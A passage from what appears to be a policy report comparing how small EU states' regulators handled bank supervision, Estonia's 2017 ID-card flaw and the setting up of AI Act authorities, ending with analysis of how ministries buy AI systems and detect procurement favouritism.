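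The MFSA inspected the bank in autumn 2015 and suggested that the FIAU look at its politically exposed customers, meaning people who hold or have held high public office and those close to them. The FIAU did so in March 2016, and in May it told the bank it had found serious breaches. The bank rejected the findings and asked for a second visit. When the inspectors returned in August, they found documents in the files that had not been there before. In September the FIAU wrote that it was "disappointed and concerned" about this, and closed the case without a penalty.

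The inspectors had enough skill to find the problems but were much worse at proving them. The FIAU had no adequate record of which files it had examined on the first visit, so it could not show what had been missing. An AI inspector could fail in the same way. If she does not record which version of a hiring tool she tested and which CVs she used, the seller can change the software before she returns and say that it always worked.

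Poor records explain only part of the failure. The FIAU also dropped findings that did not depend on missing documents, such as the bank's weak policies for politically exposed customers. It had the power to impose penalties, but its committee closed the case, and the minutes gave no clear reasons. The EBA could not establish whether the decision was well founded. The unit considered further action only in April 2017, after allegations about the bank had become public. Either fear of powerful customers or carelessness could explain this, and the records are too poor to show which.

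The FIAU denied breaking EU law, arguing that the EBA had generalised from a single case and that its own action plan had already dealt with the faults. The EBA replied that a plan covering so much of the unit's work was evidence that the old procedures had been inadequate. It asked for a supervision manual, proper records, more frequent checks on risky banks, enough trained staff and a committee willing to challenge proposals.

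The MFSA fared better. Central Banking's *EBA raises ‘serious concerns’ over Malta’s AML regime* reports that the EBA's chairman, Andrea Enria, closed the inquiry into it without opening a formal investigation, but spoke of "significant concerns" about its supervision.

Outside pressure continued for years. In November 2018 the European Commission adopted a formal opinion requiring the FIAU to comply, and the European Central Bank withdrew Pilatus Bank's licence. In 2021 the FIAU fined Pilatus nearly €5 million, five years after finding the breaches. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international rules on money laundering, put Malta on its list of countries under increased monitoring in June 2021 and removed it a year later. The listing made it harder for Maltese companies to do business with foreign banks, which gave the government a strong reason to want a competent supervisor.

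### ABLV

Latvia's case involved a much larger bank, ABLV, and a more deliberate national policy. ABLV was one of the country's biggest banks, and most of its business came from foreign customers, many of them in former Soviet countries. Successive governments had treated this kind of banking as an export industry and presented Latvia as a bridge between East and West.

In 2016, when Latvia was trying to join the OECD and the United States was pressing it to clean up its banks, the national supervisor, the Financial and Capital Market Commission, fined ABLV about €3 million for weak controls, but the bank kept the same basic business. In February 2018 the US Treasury proposed to cut ABLV off from the American financial system. It alleged that managers had made money laundering a pillar of the bank's business, that some transactions were linked to North Korea's weapons programme, and that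 the bank had bribed Latvian officials to avoid enforcement. ABLV denied the allegations, but customers withdrew their money, and within two weeks the European Central Bank declared that the bank was failing.

A lack of skill does not convincingly explain the Latvian supervisor's record with ABLV, since it had already found fault with the bank's controls and fined it. Its means were limited, and a €3 million fine could not have the effect that an American threat to dollar payments had in a few days. But stricter supervision would also have meant attacking an industry that Latvia's politicians had encouraged.

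Latvia moved fast once it risked losing access to the dollar system. Within about three months, parliament banned banks from serving many shell companies. The supervisor got a new head in 2019 and became part of the central bank in 2023. Latvia's leaders agreed that they had to act only after an American intervention. Still, a small state can evidently change a technical regime quickly when its leaders agree that they must, which supports part of the case for small-state agility.

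### Estonia's identity cards

Estonians use the chip in their identity cards to sign contracts, see their medical records and vote online. In 2017 researchers found that the chip, made by the German company Infineon, created weak keys. The Estonian Information System Authority (RIA), the government's cybersecurity agency, had to repair a system that people used every day.

The cards relied on *RSA*, a widely used form of encryption. A card chooses two large secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product, *N* = *p* × *q*. Anyone can use *N* to check a signature, but forging one requires the two primes, and working them out from *N* should take longer than anyone can wait. To save time, the Infineon chip picked only primes of a special form:

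*p* = *kM* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

Here *M* is a known number, the product of many small primes. The chip chose *k* and *a* at random, but *M* was so large that they had few possible values. An attacker could try values of *a* and calculate the rest with a known mathematical method. The researchers estimated that breaking one key of the length Estonia used would cost roughly $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing. At $20,000 a card, attacking 760,000 cards would cost about $15 billion, so mass identity theft was unlikely, though forging one rich person's signature might well have been worth the cost of breaking a single key.

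The Estonian response took about seven months:

1. On 30 August 2017 the researchers warned RIA that the flaw could affect cards issued since October 2014.
2. On 5 September the government told the public, while RIA was still verifying the claim. The cards kept working, and online voting in the October local elections went ahead.
3. From 25 October the state issued new cards that did not have the flaw. On 31 October it began to update existing ones over the internet, replacing the RSA keys with a different type that the chip could create safely.
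4. On 3 November it suspended the electronic certificates of 760,000 cards, enough for more than half the population. Owners could restore them by updating the card at home or at a police service point.
5. In April 2018 it was due to cancel the certificates that owners had still not updated.

RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* quotes an official who mentions "several technical problems" in the first days of updating, but says that nearly half of the affected cards had been updated a month later. The government knew of no identity theft resulting from the flaw.

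Keeping the cards in use for two months after the warning was risky. Suspending them in September would have protected better against attack, but no update was ready, and people would have lost access to services. The government waited until it had a fix and details of the attack were becoming public. Its early disclosure made the delay easier to defend, because people knew about the risk and could choose not to use the card.

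Estonia did not find the flaw itself, and it depended on foreign companies for both the chip and the card. Global Voices' *Identity Theft Risk Prompts Estonia to Block the Certificates* (2017) reports that the former president Toomas Hendrik Ilves thought the "real story" was the conduct of the card's manufacturer, Gemalto. He also complained that other countries with the same problem stayed silent, according to ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president*. A later doctoral thesis by Arnis Paršovs at the University of Tartu, which Harrik summarises, found several other security problems in the card's 18-year history. Estonia therefore managed the 2017 crisis well but did not run a system without faults.

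Most of the lessons drawn at the time were about having alternatives. Schneier (2017), in *Lessons Learned from the Estonian National ID Security Flaw*, quotes an article that recommends relying less on a single form of digital identity and being ready to replace encryption methods. A ministry that depends on a single vendor's AI model for a public service could follow the same advice.

RIA also differed from the other regulators in being an ordinary government agency under a ministry, with no special independence. It did not need any, because ministers wanted the cards to work and everyone would notice within hours if they failed. This fits well with Hickey's finding that rulers protect agencies whose output they need. An AI authority that tests a tool before a ministry buys it might get similar support, but one that investigates the ministry afterwards probably would not.

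### What goes with good performance

The cases offer some support for each of the usual explanations, but each also has an awkward exception.

| Factor | Supporting evidence | Awkward evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More staff | Ireland won its peers' agreement more easily after doubling its staff | Malta's FIAU found the breaches at Pilatus, then dropped the case |
| More money | Ireland used it to recruit technologists | Cyprus's budget grew fastest of the five, and this did not protect its commissioner |
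| Open appointment of leaders | Luxembourg held a public call | No figures yet show that its authority enforces the law better as a result |
| Legal independence | Ireland's DPC acted against a ministry | Estonia's RIA did well without it |
| Outside scrutiny | Malta and Latvia reformed under foreign pressure | The pressure came only after serious failures |

Outside scrutiny has the most consistent record of prompting change. In Ireland, Malta and Latvia, change followed criticism from people or bodies that the national government could not appoint or dismiss, and in Estonia the warning came from foreign researchers. The AI Act provides less of this pressure, because its board can only make recommendations about an authority's resources, whereas the EDPB could order Ireland to impose a fine.

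A lack of skill only partly explains why these regulators responded weakly. Irish, Maltese and Latvian officials all found serious problems before outsiders forced a stronger response. Better training would have helped Malta's FIAU keep records, but officials don't need a technical degree to decide whether to punish a bank.

The evidence is too thin to show which factor causes good performance. Even if each of the five factors in the table is rated only as present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and these cases cover only nine regulators, several of which changed over the period. Ireland gained staff, money and commissioners while its critics were pressing it hardest, so any of these could explain its improvement. Performance can also affect a regulator's size, since governments often enlarge a regulator because it has failed. There is no common measure of success for bank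 inspections, privacy fines and card updates.

Cyprus and Malta appointed new data protection commissioners while the GDPR stayed much the same, which allows a somewhat cleaner comparison. If investigations into ministries and parties then fell in both countries but not in Luxembourg or Estonia, and budgets and complaints had not changed, that would suggest the appointments were the cause. The authorities could make this easy to check by publishing how many cases they opened against public bodies each year and how each one ended.

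## The national authorities set up under the EU AI Act

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the AI Act, and most missed the deadline. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) found that a majority were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Many had not announced a choice or had not put their choice into law. According to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, the Commission may open infringement proceedings against a state that has not named a market surveillance authority. These proceedings can force a government to name an authority, but getting it to hire engineers this way is slow.

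### The count in June 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, published a count covering all 27 member states, dated 17 June 2026. Nine had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Twelve had partly done so. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither.

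More states have probably finished by December 2026, because several bills were well advanced in June. Poland's lower house had just passed one, and Germany's cabinet had approved another in February. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), a database published in September, lists 72 bodies in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and treats only two countries' arrangements as undefined. But it classifies Austria, Belgium and Estonia as having a central authority, and none of the three had appointed one by June. They may have done so over the summer, but it is more likely that the database includes some plans, since 12 of its 72 entries do not rest on a law, decree or other primary source.

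The June count is weak evidence that small governments are quicker. Four of the seven small states had finished, compared with five of the other 20. If the nine finished states were spread at random, four or more of them would be small about 14 per cent of the time. The count also doesn't show which states met the deadline, since some finished after it. Italy's law took effect in October 2025, Slovenia's in November and Finland's in January 2026.

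How a state legally names its authorities may matter more than its size. Cyprus, Hungary, Ireland and Malta named theirs by cabinet decision, decree or ministerial regulation, none of which needs a new act of parliament. At least eight of the twelve states that had only partly completed the process were waiting for a bill to pass.

Bureaucratic quality doesn't explain the order either, at least among the eight countries below, listed by their World Bank Government Effectiveness scores.

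| Country | Government Effectiveness | Authorities in June 2026 | How the government acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 2.11 | Named | Act of parliament, in force August 2025 |
| Luxembourg | 1.94 | Proposed | Bill introduced in December 2024 |
| Ireland | 1.77 | Named | Ministerial regulations, 2025 |
| Estonia | 1.39 | Not named | – |
| Germany | 1.06 | Proposed | Bill approved by the cabinet in February 2026 |
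| Cyprus | 0.57 | Named | Cabinet decision, 2025 |
| Malta | 0.36 | Named | Ministerial regulations, 2025 |
| Greece | 0.23 | Not named | Bill expected in June 2026 |

The four countries that had finished naming their authorities have an average score of 1.20, and the four that had not average 1.16. Eight countries are too few to rule out a modest link between early naming and state capability, but Malta and Cyprus finished before Luxembourg and Estonia, which have higher scores.

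### What a name on the list is worth

Governments still need to name an authority, because until they do, nobody has the job of hiring an AI evaluator and the finance ministry has no reason to pay for one. Companies also need to know whom to ask about the rules. Each state must also choose a single point of contact. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* describes this as the office through which the AI Office and other countries' authorities reach that state's regulators.

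The label can be a poor guide to capacity, as Spain and Cyprus show. Spain set up a dedicated AI supervisory agency in 2023, before the EU adopted the Act. Spain still counted as half-finished in June 2026 because its notifying authority existed only in a draft law. Cyprus counted as finished, although its AI bill was still out for consultation that September.

Sources disagree about which member state implemented the Act first. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *Annual Report & Financial Statements* for 2025 describes Malta as the first to publish legislation that fully implements the Act. The Future of Life Institute says Italy was first. Denmark's parliament had passed a law by May 2025, but it covered only the practices the Act bans. Each claim depends on how much a law must cover to count as implementing the Act.

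By June, all 27 states had also listed the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen and data protection offices, as the Act requires. These bodies can ask for documents about high-risk systems. Hungary and Latvia list one each, Malta lists ten, and Belgium, Germany and Spain list 20 each. Governments could comply by naming offices that already existed, so even a long list doesn't show whether any of those offices employs someone who could understand the documents.

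A government can also set up its authorities early but in a way that makes political interference easier. Hungary's market surveillance authority is the Minister for Enterprise Development. If a rejected job applicant complained about a CV-ranking tool used by the interior ministry, the minister would have to investigate a cabinet colleague's department, and the skill of his engineers would make little difference. Ireland's arrangement is safer because, although the enterprise minister is the contact point and one of the notifying authorities, other bodies hold the market surveillance powers.

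### Denmark's missing supervisor

In August 2026 Danish media reported that Denmark had not yet appointed a supervisor for the AI Act. This report and the June count are both correct, because they refer to different parts of the Act.

Denmark split the work between two laws. The first was meant to set up supervision of banned AI systems, according to the minister's speech in Folketinget's *Forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens*. Its final text, Retsinformation's *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025), names three authorities. The Agency for Digital Government covers manipulation, social scoring, the scraping of faces from the internet, and emotion recognition at work and in schools. The data protection authority covers crime prediction based on profiling, and software that uses biometric data to infer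 traits such as religion. The Court Administration covers the courts' use of banned systems outside their judicial work.

The law allows inspectors from these authorities to enter business premises without a court order, examine an AI system on the spot and bring independent experts. They can also stop a company from supplying a system while they check whether it is safe.

A second law was supposed to cover the rest. Stage (2025), then the digital minister, sent a draft out for consultation until 8 October 2025. The law was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to Danske Regioner (2025), the association of Danish regions. The government introduced the bill, but it lapsed when Denmark held an election in March. The Act's transparency rules, which require chatbots to identify themselves and deepfakes to carry a label, therefore began to apply in August with no Danish authority to supervise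 them.

B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) quotes Johan Busse, chairman of the Danish Data Ethics Council, as saying that a citizen who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. It also quotes an industry association's objection that companies cannot put off compliance until the next parliamentary year. The ministry said it expected to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible in that year.

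Denmark has the highest Government Effectiveness score in the table, so weak administration probably doesn't explain the gap. Its officials had a bill ready, but an election delayed it. A count in September would have shown a similar gap between national law and the Act in other well-run countries, possibly for different reasons.

### Malta's authority and its many jobs

Malta gave nearly all of its AI oversight to the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA). The MDIA is the market surveillance authority for every use of AI except law enforcement, as well as the notifying authority, the contact point and Malta's representative on the EU's AI board. The data protection commissioner supervises law enforcement uses, which are among the most sensitive to oversee. The commissioner's office had two technical employees in 2024.

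The MDIA is larger, with 44 employees in 2025, up from 32 the year before. The unit that evaluates AI models for the whole EU had 36 in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The MDIA publishes its staff by category as percentages, which convert to the following numbers.

| Category | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Technical or specialised | 36% | 16 |
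| Middle management | 27% | 12 |
| Senior management | 16% | 7 |
| Administrative | 14% | 6 |
| Other | 7% | 3 |

It therefore has about 19 managers and 16 technical or specialised staff. Some of the managers may well be engineers, and some of the specialists may be lawyers. But 16 is close to the hypothetical team of 20 and is respectable for a country of Malta's size.

These people do much more than supervise AI. The authority also:

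- supervises cybersecurity certification and is preparing to check the security of connected products under another EU law;
- enforces most of the EU's Data Act, and registers services and organisations under the Data Governance Act;
- is developing Malta's digital identity wallet, an app with which people will be able to prove who they are across the EU;
- runs a hub for start-ups and other organisations, with a supercomputer that cost €1.5 million;
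- awards scholarships, pays for coding courses and has taught robotics at 30 summer-school centres;
- works on national policy for AI, blockchain and quantum technology.

In 2025 it also gave its views on more than 700 policy documents and other legal instruments. An even split of the 16 specialists among AI, cybersecurity, data, blockchain, quantum technology, the wallet, the hub and the sandbox (a programme for testing new technology) would put two in each field. The real split is surely uneven, but the authority does not publish how many work on AI enforcement.

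The growth in staff is hard to interpret for the same reason. The annual report mentions recruitment for the wallet and an expanding team at the start-up hub, and the authority absorbed a digital skills foundation in January 2025. These changes could account for most of the 12 additional employees. The report also doesn't describe how the authority chose the people it hired, so it can't be used to judge whether patronage played a part. The authority won a Maltese award for personnel management that year, which may reflect good training and flexible hours but isn't evidence of how it selected staff.

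Money does not seem to be the main constraint. The authority devoted €2.5 million to AI initiatives in 2025, which would pay for 20 specialists at €70,000 each and leave €1.1 million. But this was not an enforcement budget, as the authority's breakdown includes grant schemes, events, professional fees and information services, and has no separate item for inspections or tests.

### Promoting the companies it inspects

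The MDIA's stated mission is to be the national body that "directs and facilitates the secure and optimal uptake of digital innovation". It actively pursues the promotional part of this mission. In 2025 it took part in technology fairs in Berlin, London, Dubai and Lisbon through a programme called inMalta, to help attract investment, and its hub supported 57 start-ups, up from seven. The authority also answers to the economy minister, who has good reason to want more technology companies in Malta.

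Suppose one of those start-ups sells a CV-ranking tool, trained on the authority's supercomputer, that penalises women. An MDIA inspector who ordered the company to withdraw it would be damaging one of her own organisation's successes. This conflict would exist even in a country that recruited officials purely on merit. Small size makes it more likely, because a country with few specialists has an incentive to put them all in one organisation.

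This arrangement has some advantages. Start-ups that already know the authority may ask for advice before they sell anything, and the engineers who run a supercomputer learn how companies train models. The MDIA has separate units for regulation and for the hub, though both answer to the same chief executive. Lithuania separated the jobs further by giving market surveillance to its communications regulator and making the Innovation Agency, which supports businesses, only the notifying authority.

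### The blockchain certificates

The MDIA has worked with a new technology before. Its original job in 2018 was to certify blockchain systems, which are shared records kept by many computers at once, and smart contracts, the programs that run on them. Certification was voluntary, and a company could pay for an assessment if it thought a certificate would reassure its customers.

The authority has since replaced the scheme with a broader framework for assessing technology. The scheme was voluntary, so it gave officials practice only if companies applied, but the authority's 2025 report does not give the number of blockchain certificates it issued. The authority still runs a scheme for recognising outside technical experts, but handled only nine applications under it in 2025, including six renewals, two new approvals and one rejection.

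The most visible result of the 2018 scheme is Malta's technology authority itself. It already had staff, a board and some experience of assessment when the AI Act arrived, so Malta could name it quickly. This history can be read as a head start or as a warning. The authority adapted after its first programme faded, but it also showed that it can keep growing whether or not its assessments are in demand. The AI Act at least removes the problem of demand, because companies can't opt out of market surveillance.

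### Cyprus before its law

Cyprus's Council of Ministers named the country's authorities in 2025. It made the Commissioner of Communications the market surveillance authority, notifying authority and contact point, and gave the data protection commissioner some responsibilities. Politis' *Cyprus Moves to Implement EU AI Rulebook* describes two bills that were to follow. The first, the Artificial Intelligence Law of 2026, was open for consultation until 16 September. It would settle which authority does what, define their powers and create an AI sandbox. The second would set up an AI directorate inside the communications commissioner's office.

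A representative of that office told Politis that there was no institutional vacuum, because the 2025 decision already assigned the responsibilities. The office also said that Cyprus needs a national law to define the authorities' powers of inspection, supervision and punishment. If so, the country had supervisors whose powers over companies were still undefined a year after the deadline. This is better than having no supervisor, since the office can at least prepare, answer questions and attend meetings in Brussels, but a company could reasonably question whether it had to reply to the office's letters.

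The technical capacity would come from the directorate, but Politis reports neither a number of posts nor a budget for it. The commissioner's earlier doubts about taking on the EU's law on online platforms are a reason to worry about both. Cyprus passed that law about 17 months late. If it passed the AI law equally late, in January 2027, it would have 11 months to advertise posts, select people and train them before the high-risk rules apply.

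The other Cypriot supervisor is the data protection commissioner, whom the president appointed in 2025 without an open call. Her office can still supervise AI well if it has good technical staff and she lets them work.

Malta and Cyprus reached the same status in June 2026 with very different resources. The Maltese authority has staff, but how much time they have for AI is unknown. Cyprus has a plan for a directorate, and whether it becomes a working unit will depend more on the state budget than on either bill.

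### One authority or fifteen

Ireland did the opposite of Malta and made 15 existing bodies market surveillance authorities. The government planned to open a national AI office by 2 August 2026 to coordinate them and take over as the contact point. Two-thirds of the countries in Cabas Arráiz's database have also divided enforcement among several bodies.

Existing regulators have the advantage of knowing their industries. A financial supervisor knows how banks decide who gets a loan, and a medicines regulator knows how hospitals use software. But each may also need someone who can test a model, and a shared team is a much cheaper way to provide one. Suppose each of Ireland's 15 authorities has a case that needs an AI evaluator in one month out of five. If each hires its own, 12 of the 15 evaluators have no case in an average month. A central office with six evaluators could give every case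 its own evaluator in 98 per cent of months.

The calculation assumes that cases arrive independently, which would not hold if one popular model failed in banks, hospitals and schools in the same week. It also assumes that an evaluator can move from a loan model to a medical scanner, which may be optimistic. Even so, Ireland's AI office could do more good by giving 15 bodies a shared pool of engineers than by hosting their meetings.

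The choice is harder for a smaller country. A Latvian ministry's report recommends 12 to 14 market surveillance authorities, nearly as many as Ireland has, for a population of less than two million. That would divide the country's few specialists among them, unless the authorities shared a technical unit.

Patronage complicates the choice between one authority and several. If one authority does everything, a party can protect every ministry by controlling the appointment of its director. Dividing the work gives limited protection, because usually only one authority is responsible for a particular use of AI. A minister who wants to protect his hiring tool needs to control only that authority, even if 14 others are independent. A small patronage-based state would probably do better to concentrate its specialists in one authority and take the choice of director away from the minister.

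Luxembourg settled on a plan early. A bill from December 2024 would make its data protection authority, which fined Amazon in 2021, the main supervisor. Parliament had still not passed the bill 18 months later, in June 2026.

Estonia had not appointed any authorities by June. The economics ministry represented it at a meeting of the EU's AI board in 2024, and Cabas Arráiz classifies its model as centralised. How well Estonia repaired its identity cards in 2017 suggests that it can supervise technology. But that was an emergency in which every delay did visible harm. Naming an AI authority was not urgent in the same way, and a government that expected the EU to postpone the high-risk rules had even less reason to hurry.

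Greece hadn't appointed anyone either, and its digital ministry was due to draft legislation in June 2026. The law could copy the safeguards that protect the Greek tax authority. If it instead leaves supervision inside the ministry, the minister who promotes digital government will also be responsible for identifying its faults.

Many governments have chosen the simpler option of turning to their telecommunications regulator. In 11 member states, that regulator already has a leading role in AI supervision, or the government has proposed or signalled one. They include Cyprus, Lithuania and Slovenia among the small states and Germany among the large ones. This is sensible where patronage is a concern, because EU law already requires these regulators to be independent, and they employ engineers. But engineers who can trace radio interference still have to learn how to detect bias in AI models.

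### First inspections and sandboxes

The best evidence about any of these authorities would be how it examines an AI system. They can't yet enforce the high-risk rules, which begin to apply in December 2027, so the absence of a case against a CV-ranking tool isn't evidence either way. But the Act's bans already apply. Since February 2025, for example, employers have been barred in most cases from using software to infer employees' emotions from their faces or voices, and an authority with the right powers and people could check whether they comply.

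Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026), published in September, announces that the Danish agency has completed its first inspections for banned AI practices, apparently including the telemarketing industry. Denmark's framework still looked incomplete at the time, because its second law was missing. Cyprus, whose framework looked complete, was still consulting on what its inspectors would be allowed to do.

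The Maltese authority's work on AI in 2025 was mainly guidance and policy. It opened a helpdesk, published advice for companies and held more than 15 information and engagement sessions. Its annual report mentions no inspection, technical test or fine under the AI Act. This is normal for a new regulator's first year, and good advice may prevent violations, although prevented violations can't be counted. But this record doesn't show whether the authority can investigate a company or a ministry.

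*Regulatory sandboxes* could provide evidence sooner. In a sandbox, a company develops or tests a product under an authority's guidance before selling it widely, so officials can examine real systems without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Malta has run a general technology sandbox for some years. Ten applications were active in 2025. The authority admitted two new participants, and three left after completing all their agreed milestones. Other member states asked the authority to present its methods, and it contributed to the EU's rules for AI sandboxes.

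That experience is useful, but it predates the AI sandbox, whose structure Malta set out in its 2025 regulations. An outsider also can't tell from the completion of an agreed milestone whether officials found anything wrong. Lithuania has launched pilots of an AI sandbox, and Cyprus's bill provides for one.

A sandbox is a cheap way for a small authority to train staff, because the company supplies the system, the data and the engineers who understand it. But officials may become biased towards the product. If the same two specialists help a start-up meet the requirements and later inspect what it sells, they will be checking their own advice. Authorities could publish which tests they ran in each sandbox, what failed and what the company changed, with trade secrets removed. Readers could then judge whether the staff can find faults in a model, without waiting years for the first contested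 fine to reach a court.

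## Buying AI systems for the state

A market surveillance authority checks AI systems that are already on sale or in use, so a ministry's first protection against a bad one is to buy carefully. Bosio, Djankov and colleagues (2022) note that public agencies often lack the incentives and administrative capacity that many large private buyers have. Every country therefore limits what its purchasing officials may decide for themselves. These limits give some protection against dishonest officials, but they don't help officials tell a good AI system from a bad one.

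If the interior ministry with 4,000 applications for sixty posts decides to buy a CV-ranking tool, either ignorance or favouritism can spoil the purchase at any stage.

### Writing the specification

A ministry buying an AI system first has to describe what it wants. If nobody there knows what such software can do, the easiest people to ask are the companies that sell it. The ministry then has to trust that a company's list of requirements describes the job and not just the company's own product.

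An official can favour a company through the choice of scoring criteria and still follow every rule afterwards. For example, a ministry might award up to 40 points for price, 40 for test results and 20 for previous contracts with the ministry, which new bidders cannot earn.

| | Favoured company | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €300,000 | €200,000 |
| Points for price (40 × lowest price ÷ own price) | 26.7 | 40 |
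| Points for test results | 30 | 32 |
| Points for previous contracts | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 76.7 | 72 |

The rival's tool is cheaper and did better in the test, but it loses because the criteria award 20 points for previous contracts. Anyone who applies the criteria honestly will get the same result, so checking the arithmetic won't reveal the favour. An outsider would have to ask why previous contracts were worth that many points, and the ministry might have a good answer, such as a bad experience with an unknown seller.

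### Judging the seller's claims

A seller may advertise that its tool is 95 per cent accurate. If 200 of the 4,000 applicants are suitable, a tool that rejected everyone would also be 95 per cent accurate, because it would be right about the other 3,800. A more useful measure is how many of the 200 the tool places among its top 400. An official without statistical training has to trust that the seller chose a meaningful measure and tested the tool on people similar to the ministry's applicants.

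A biased panel can accept a friend's figures without proof but ask a rival bidder for proof. This is hard to detect because careful buyers also ask for proof.

### Running a trial

The ministry can test the tool on past applications, but a small trial can mislead it. If the tool places 16 of 20 suitable people near the top, its success rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 58 to 92 per cent. If it places 160 of 200 near the top, the rate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 74 to 85 per cent. A buyer who can't do this calculation has to trust whoever says the trial was large enough.

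The trial is also worthless if the seller has seen the test applications beforehand. An official could leak them to a favoured company, just as some Brazilian officials handed out examination answers in advance.

### Contract terms on data and audit

The contract determines what the ministry can check later. The ministry needs the right to test the tool, keep its logs, be told about changes to the model before they take effect, and export its data in a usable form. It must also settle whether the seller may use applicants' CVs to train other products. Without a lawyer and an engineer who understand these points, the ministry will probably sign the seller's standard terms without knowing whether they are fair.

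Leaving a supplier can be expensive even when the contract allows it. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on national control over AI, Tran (2026) writes that a public service changing its cloud provider may have to rewrite applications, move large datasets, replace identity and monitoring services, rebuild fine-tuned models and retrain staff. Tran uses the term *retained option value* for the practical alternatives a buyer still has after committing to a technology.

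Suppose the ministry needs the CV-ranking tool for three more years, a rival would provide it for €80,000 a year, and switching would cost €90,000. The current seller can charge up to €110,000 a year before the ministry would save money by switching. A favoured company can therefore bid low to win the contract and recover the money later through amendments, which attract less attention than the original award.

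### Checking performance after delivery

The ministry will see how the people it hires perform, but not how rejected applicants would have done. A tool that overlooks good candidates can therefore seem successful for years. In each round, experienced recruiters could check the tool by reading 150 randomly chosen low-ranked applications without knowing how it had ranked them. If 2 per cent of the low-ranked applicants were suitable, the sample would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. This check takes some of the recruiters' time but doesn't require engineers.

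A ministry that skips this check has to rely on the seller's reports. The officials who chose the tool have little reason to look for faults, and even less if the seller is a friend of the minister. *Careers, Connections, and Corruption Risks* (Charron, Dahlström and colleagues, 2016) describes court testimony from the Spanish scandal over Francisco Correa's companies. Public employees said their superiors told them which contractor had to win and threatened to dismiss them if they complained. Some kept quiet even though they thought the materials were so poor that the finished work might collapse.

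### Merit-based careers and single bids

Charron and colleagues also tested whether corruption risks are generally lower where officials' careers don't depend on connections. They used 1.4 million contracts that public bodies in 26 EU countries awarded between 2009 and 2013. Their main measure of risk was the share of contracts in each region that received only one bid, in markets that normally have competition.

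The measure of merit comes from a 2013 telephone survey that included more than 18,000 public employees. The employees placed themselves on a ten-point scale between the view that hard work brings success in the public sector and the view that luck and connections matter more. On a scale where higher numbers mean more merit, regional averages ranged from 2.1 in north-western Bulgaria to 5.6 in South West England.

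Single bids seem to be a reasonable warning sign. Regions with more of them also had more reported bribery (a correlation of 0.53), and contracts with one bidder cost about 7 per cent more relative to the buyer's estimate.

Charron and colleagues compared up to 185 regions in 20 countries. Each extra point in public employees' scores for merit was associated with a drop of 9 to 14 percentage points in the share of contracts with a single bidder, depending on which regional differences the researchers allowed for. The drop shrank to 5 percentage points, but remained statistically significant, when they also allowed for press freedom, ethnic diversity and the age of each country's democracy. The pattern also appeared within countries. In Spain, about 18 per cent of contracts in Andalusia had a single bidder, compared with 4 per cent in Navarre, where public employees gave merit a higher score.

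They estimate that the EU would save €13 billion to €20 billion a year if every region were at least as meritocratic as Baden-Württemberg. This assumes that merit hiring causes the difference. To support this, they used each region's literacy in 1880 and share of Protestants as historical influences on merit hiring. The method works only if neither affects procurement today in any other way, which is doubtful, since early literacy could also have led to a stronger press.

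The survey covered public employees in general, not just procurement staff, and asked about connections of any kind, including nonpolitical ones. The procurement data exclude contracts below the EU's publication thresholds (which were about €125,000 for services), so many small AI purchases would not appear.

The study excludes Malta, which had too few contracts. Single bids would also be harder to interpret in such a small market. Suppose each capable seller has an independent 30 per cent chance of bidding. With ten sellers, about 12 per cent of the tenders that attract any bids will attract only one. With two, the number Shareef thought a small island state might find for a digital identity system, the figure is 82 per cent, even if everyone is honest. A fair test would compare a small state with other small states buying the same product.

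### Repeat suppliers in Greece

Another possible warning sign is a public body that keeps buying from the same company. *Recurrence as a Governance Signal* (Fountoukidis, Dafli and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London School of Economics (LSE), examines this pattern using the Greek contract registry. The registry has almost 2.2 million awards by 3,265 public bodies from 2018 to 2025, including small contracts that the EU's data omit.

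For each of twelve types of purchase, they trained a model to predict which buyers and suppliers would do business in the following year. The model used three measures:

- *Historical frequency* is the number of earlier years in which the two had a contract.
- *Preferential attachment* is the number of suppliers the buyer has, multiplied by the number of public customers the supplier has. A buyer with 20 suppliers and a supplier with 50 customers score 1,000.
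- An adapted *Adamic–Adar index* adds 1/log *n* for each past award between the two, where *n* is the number of entities linked to that award in the data. It is meant to pick out specialised purchases, but if *n* hardly varies, it is little more than a count of past awards.

Given one pair that did business the next year and one that did not, the model scored the first higher 80 to 96 per cent of the time. This comparison was made easier by including pairs that had never dealt with each other. The model identified only about 31 per cent of the pairs that did business, on average, and about 55 per cent of its positive predictions were correct.

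The researchers also measured how concentrated each public body's spending was among suppliers, using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' shares. A body that splits its spending equally among four suppliers scores 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, and one that uses a single supplier scores 1. Scores for the same type of purchase ranged from 0.008 to 1. Fountoukidis and colleagues suggest that auditors could look first at a body that scores above 0.7 when similar bodies score below 0.1.

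The score could help a small audit office decide where to start, but a high score isn't evidence of favouritism. A hospital may keep buying from one company because few others have the necessary certificates, or because a framework agreement requires it. An official who rotates contracts among four friendly companies would get a low score. The registry lacks data on subcontracting, amendments and performance, so the score also wouldn't detect a company that bids low and raises its price later.

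The twelve types of purchase include medical supplies, road works and cleaning, but not software. A ministry that buys its first AI system has no pattern of repeat purchases to examine. The researchers also did not check whether the public bodies with unusual scores were the ones where auditors had found problems.

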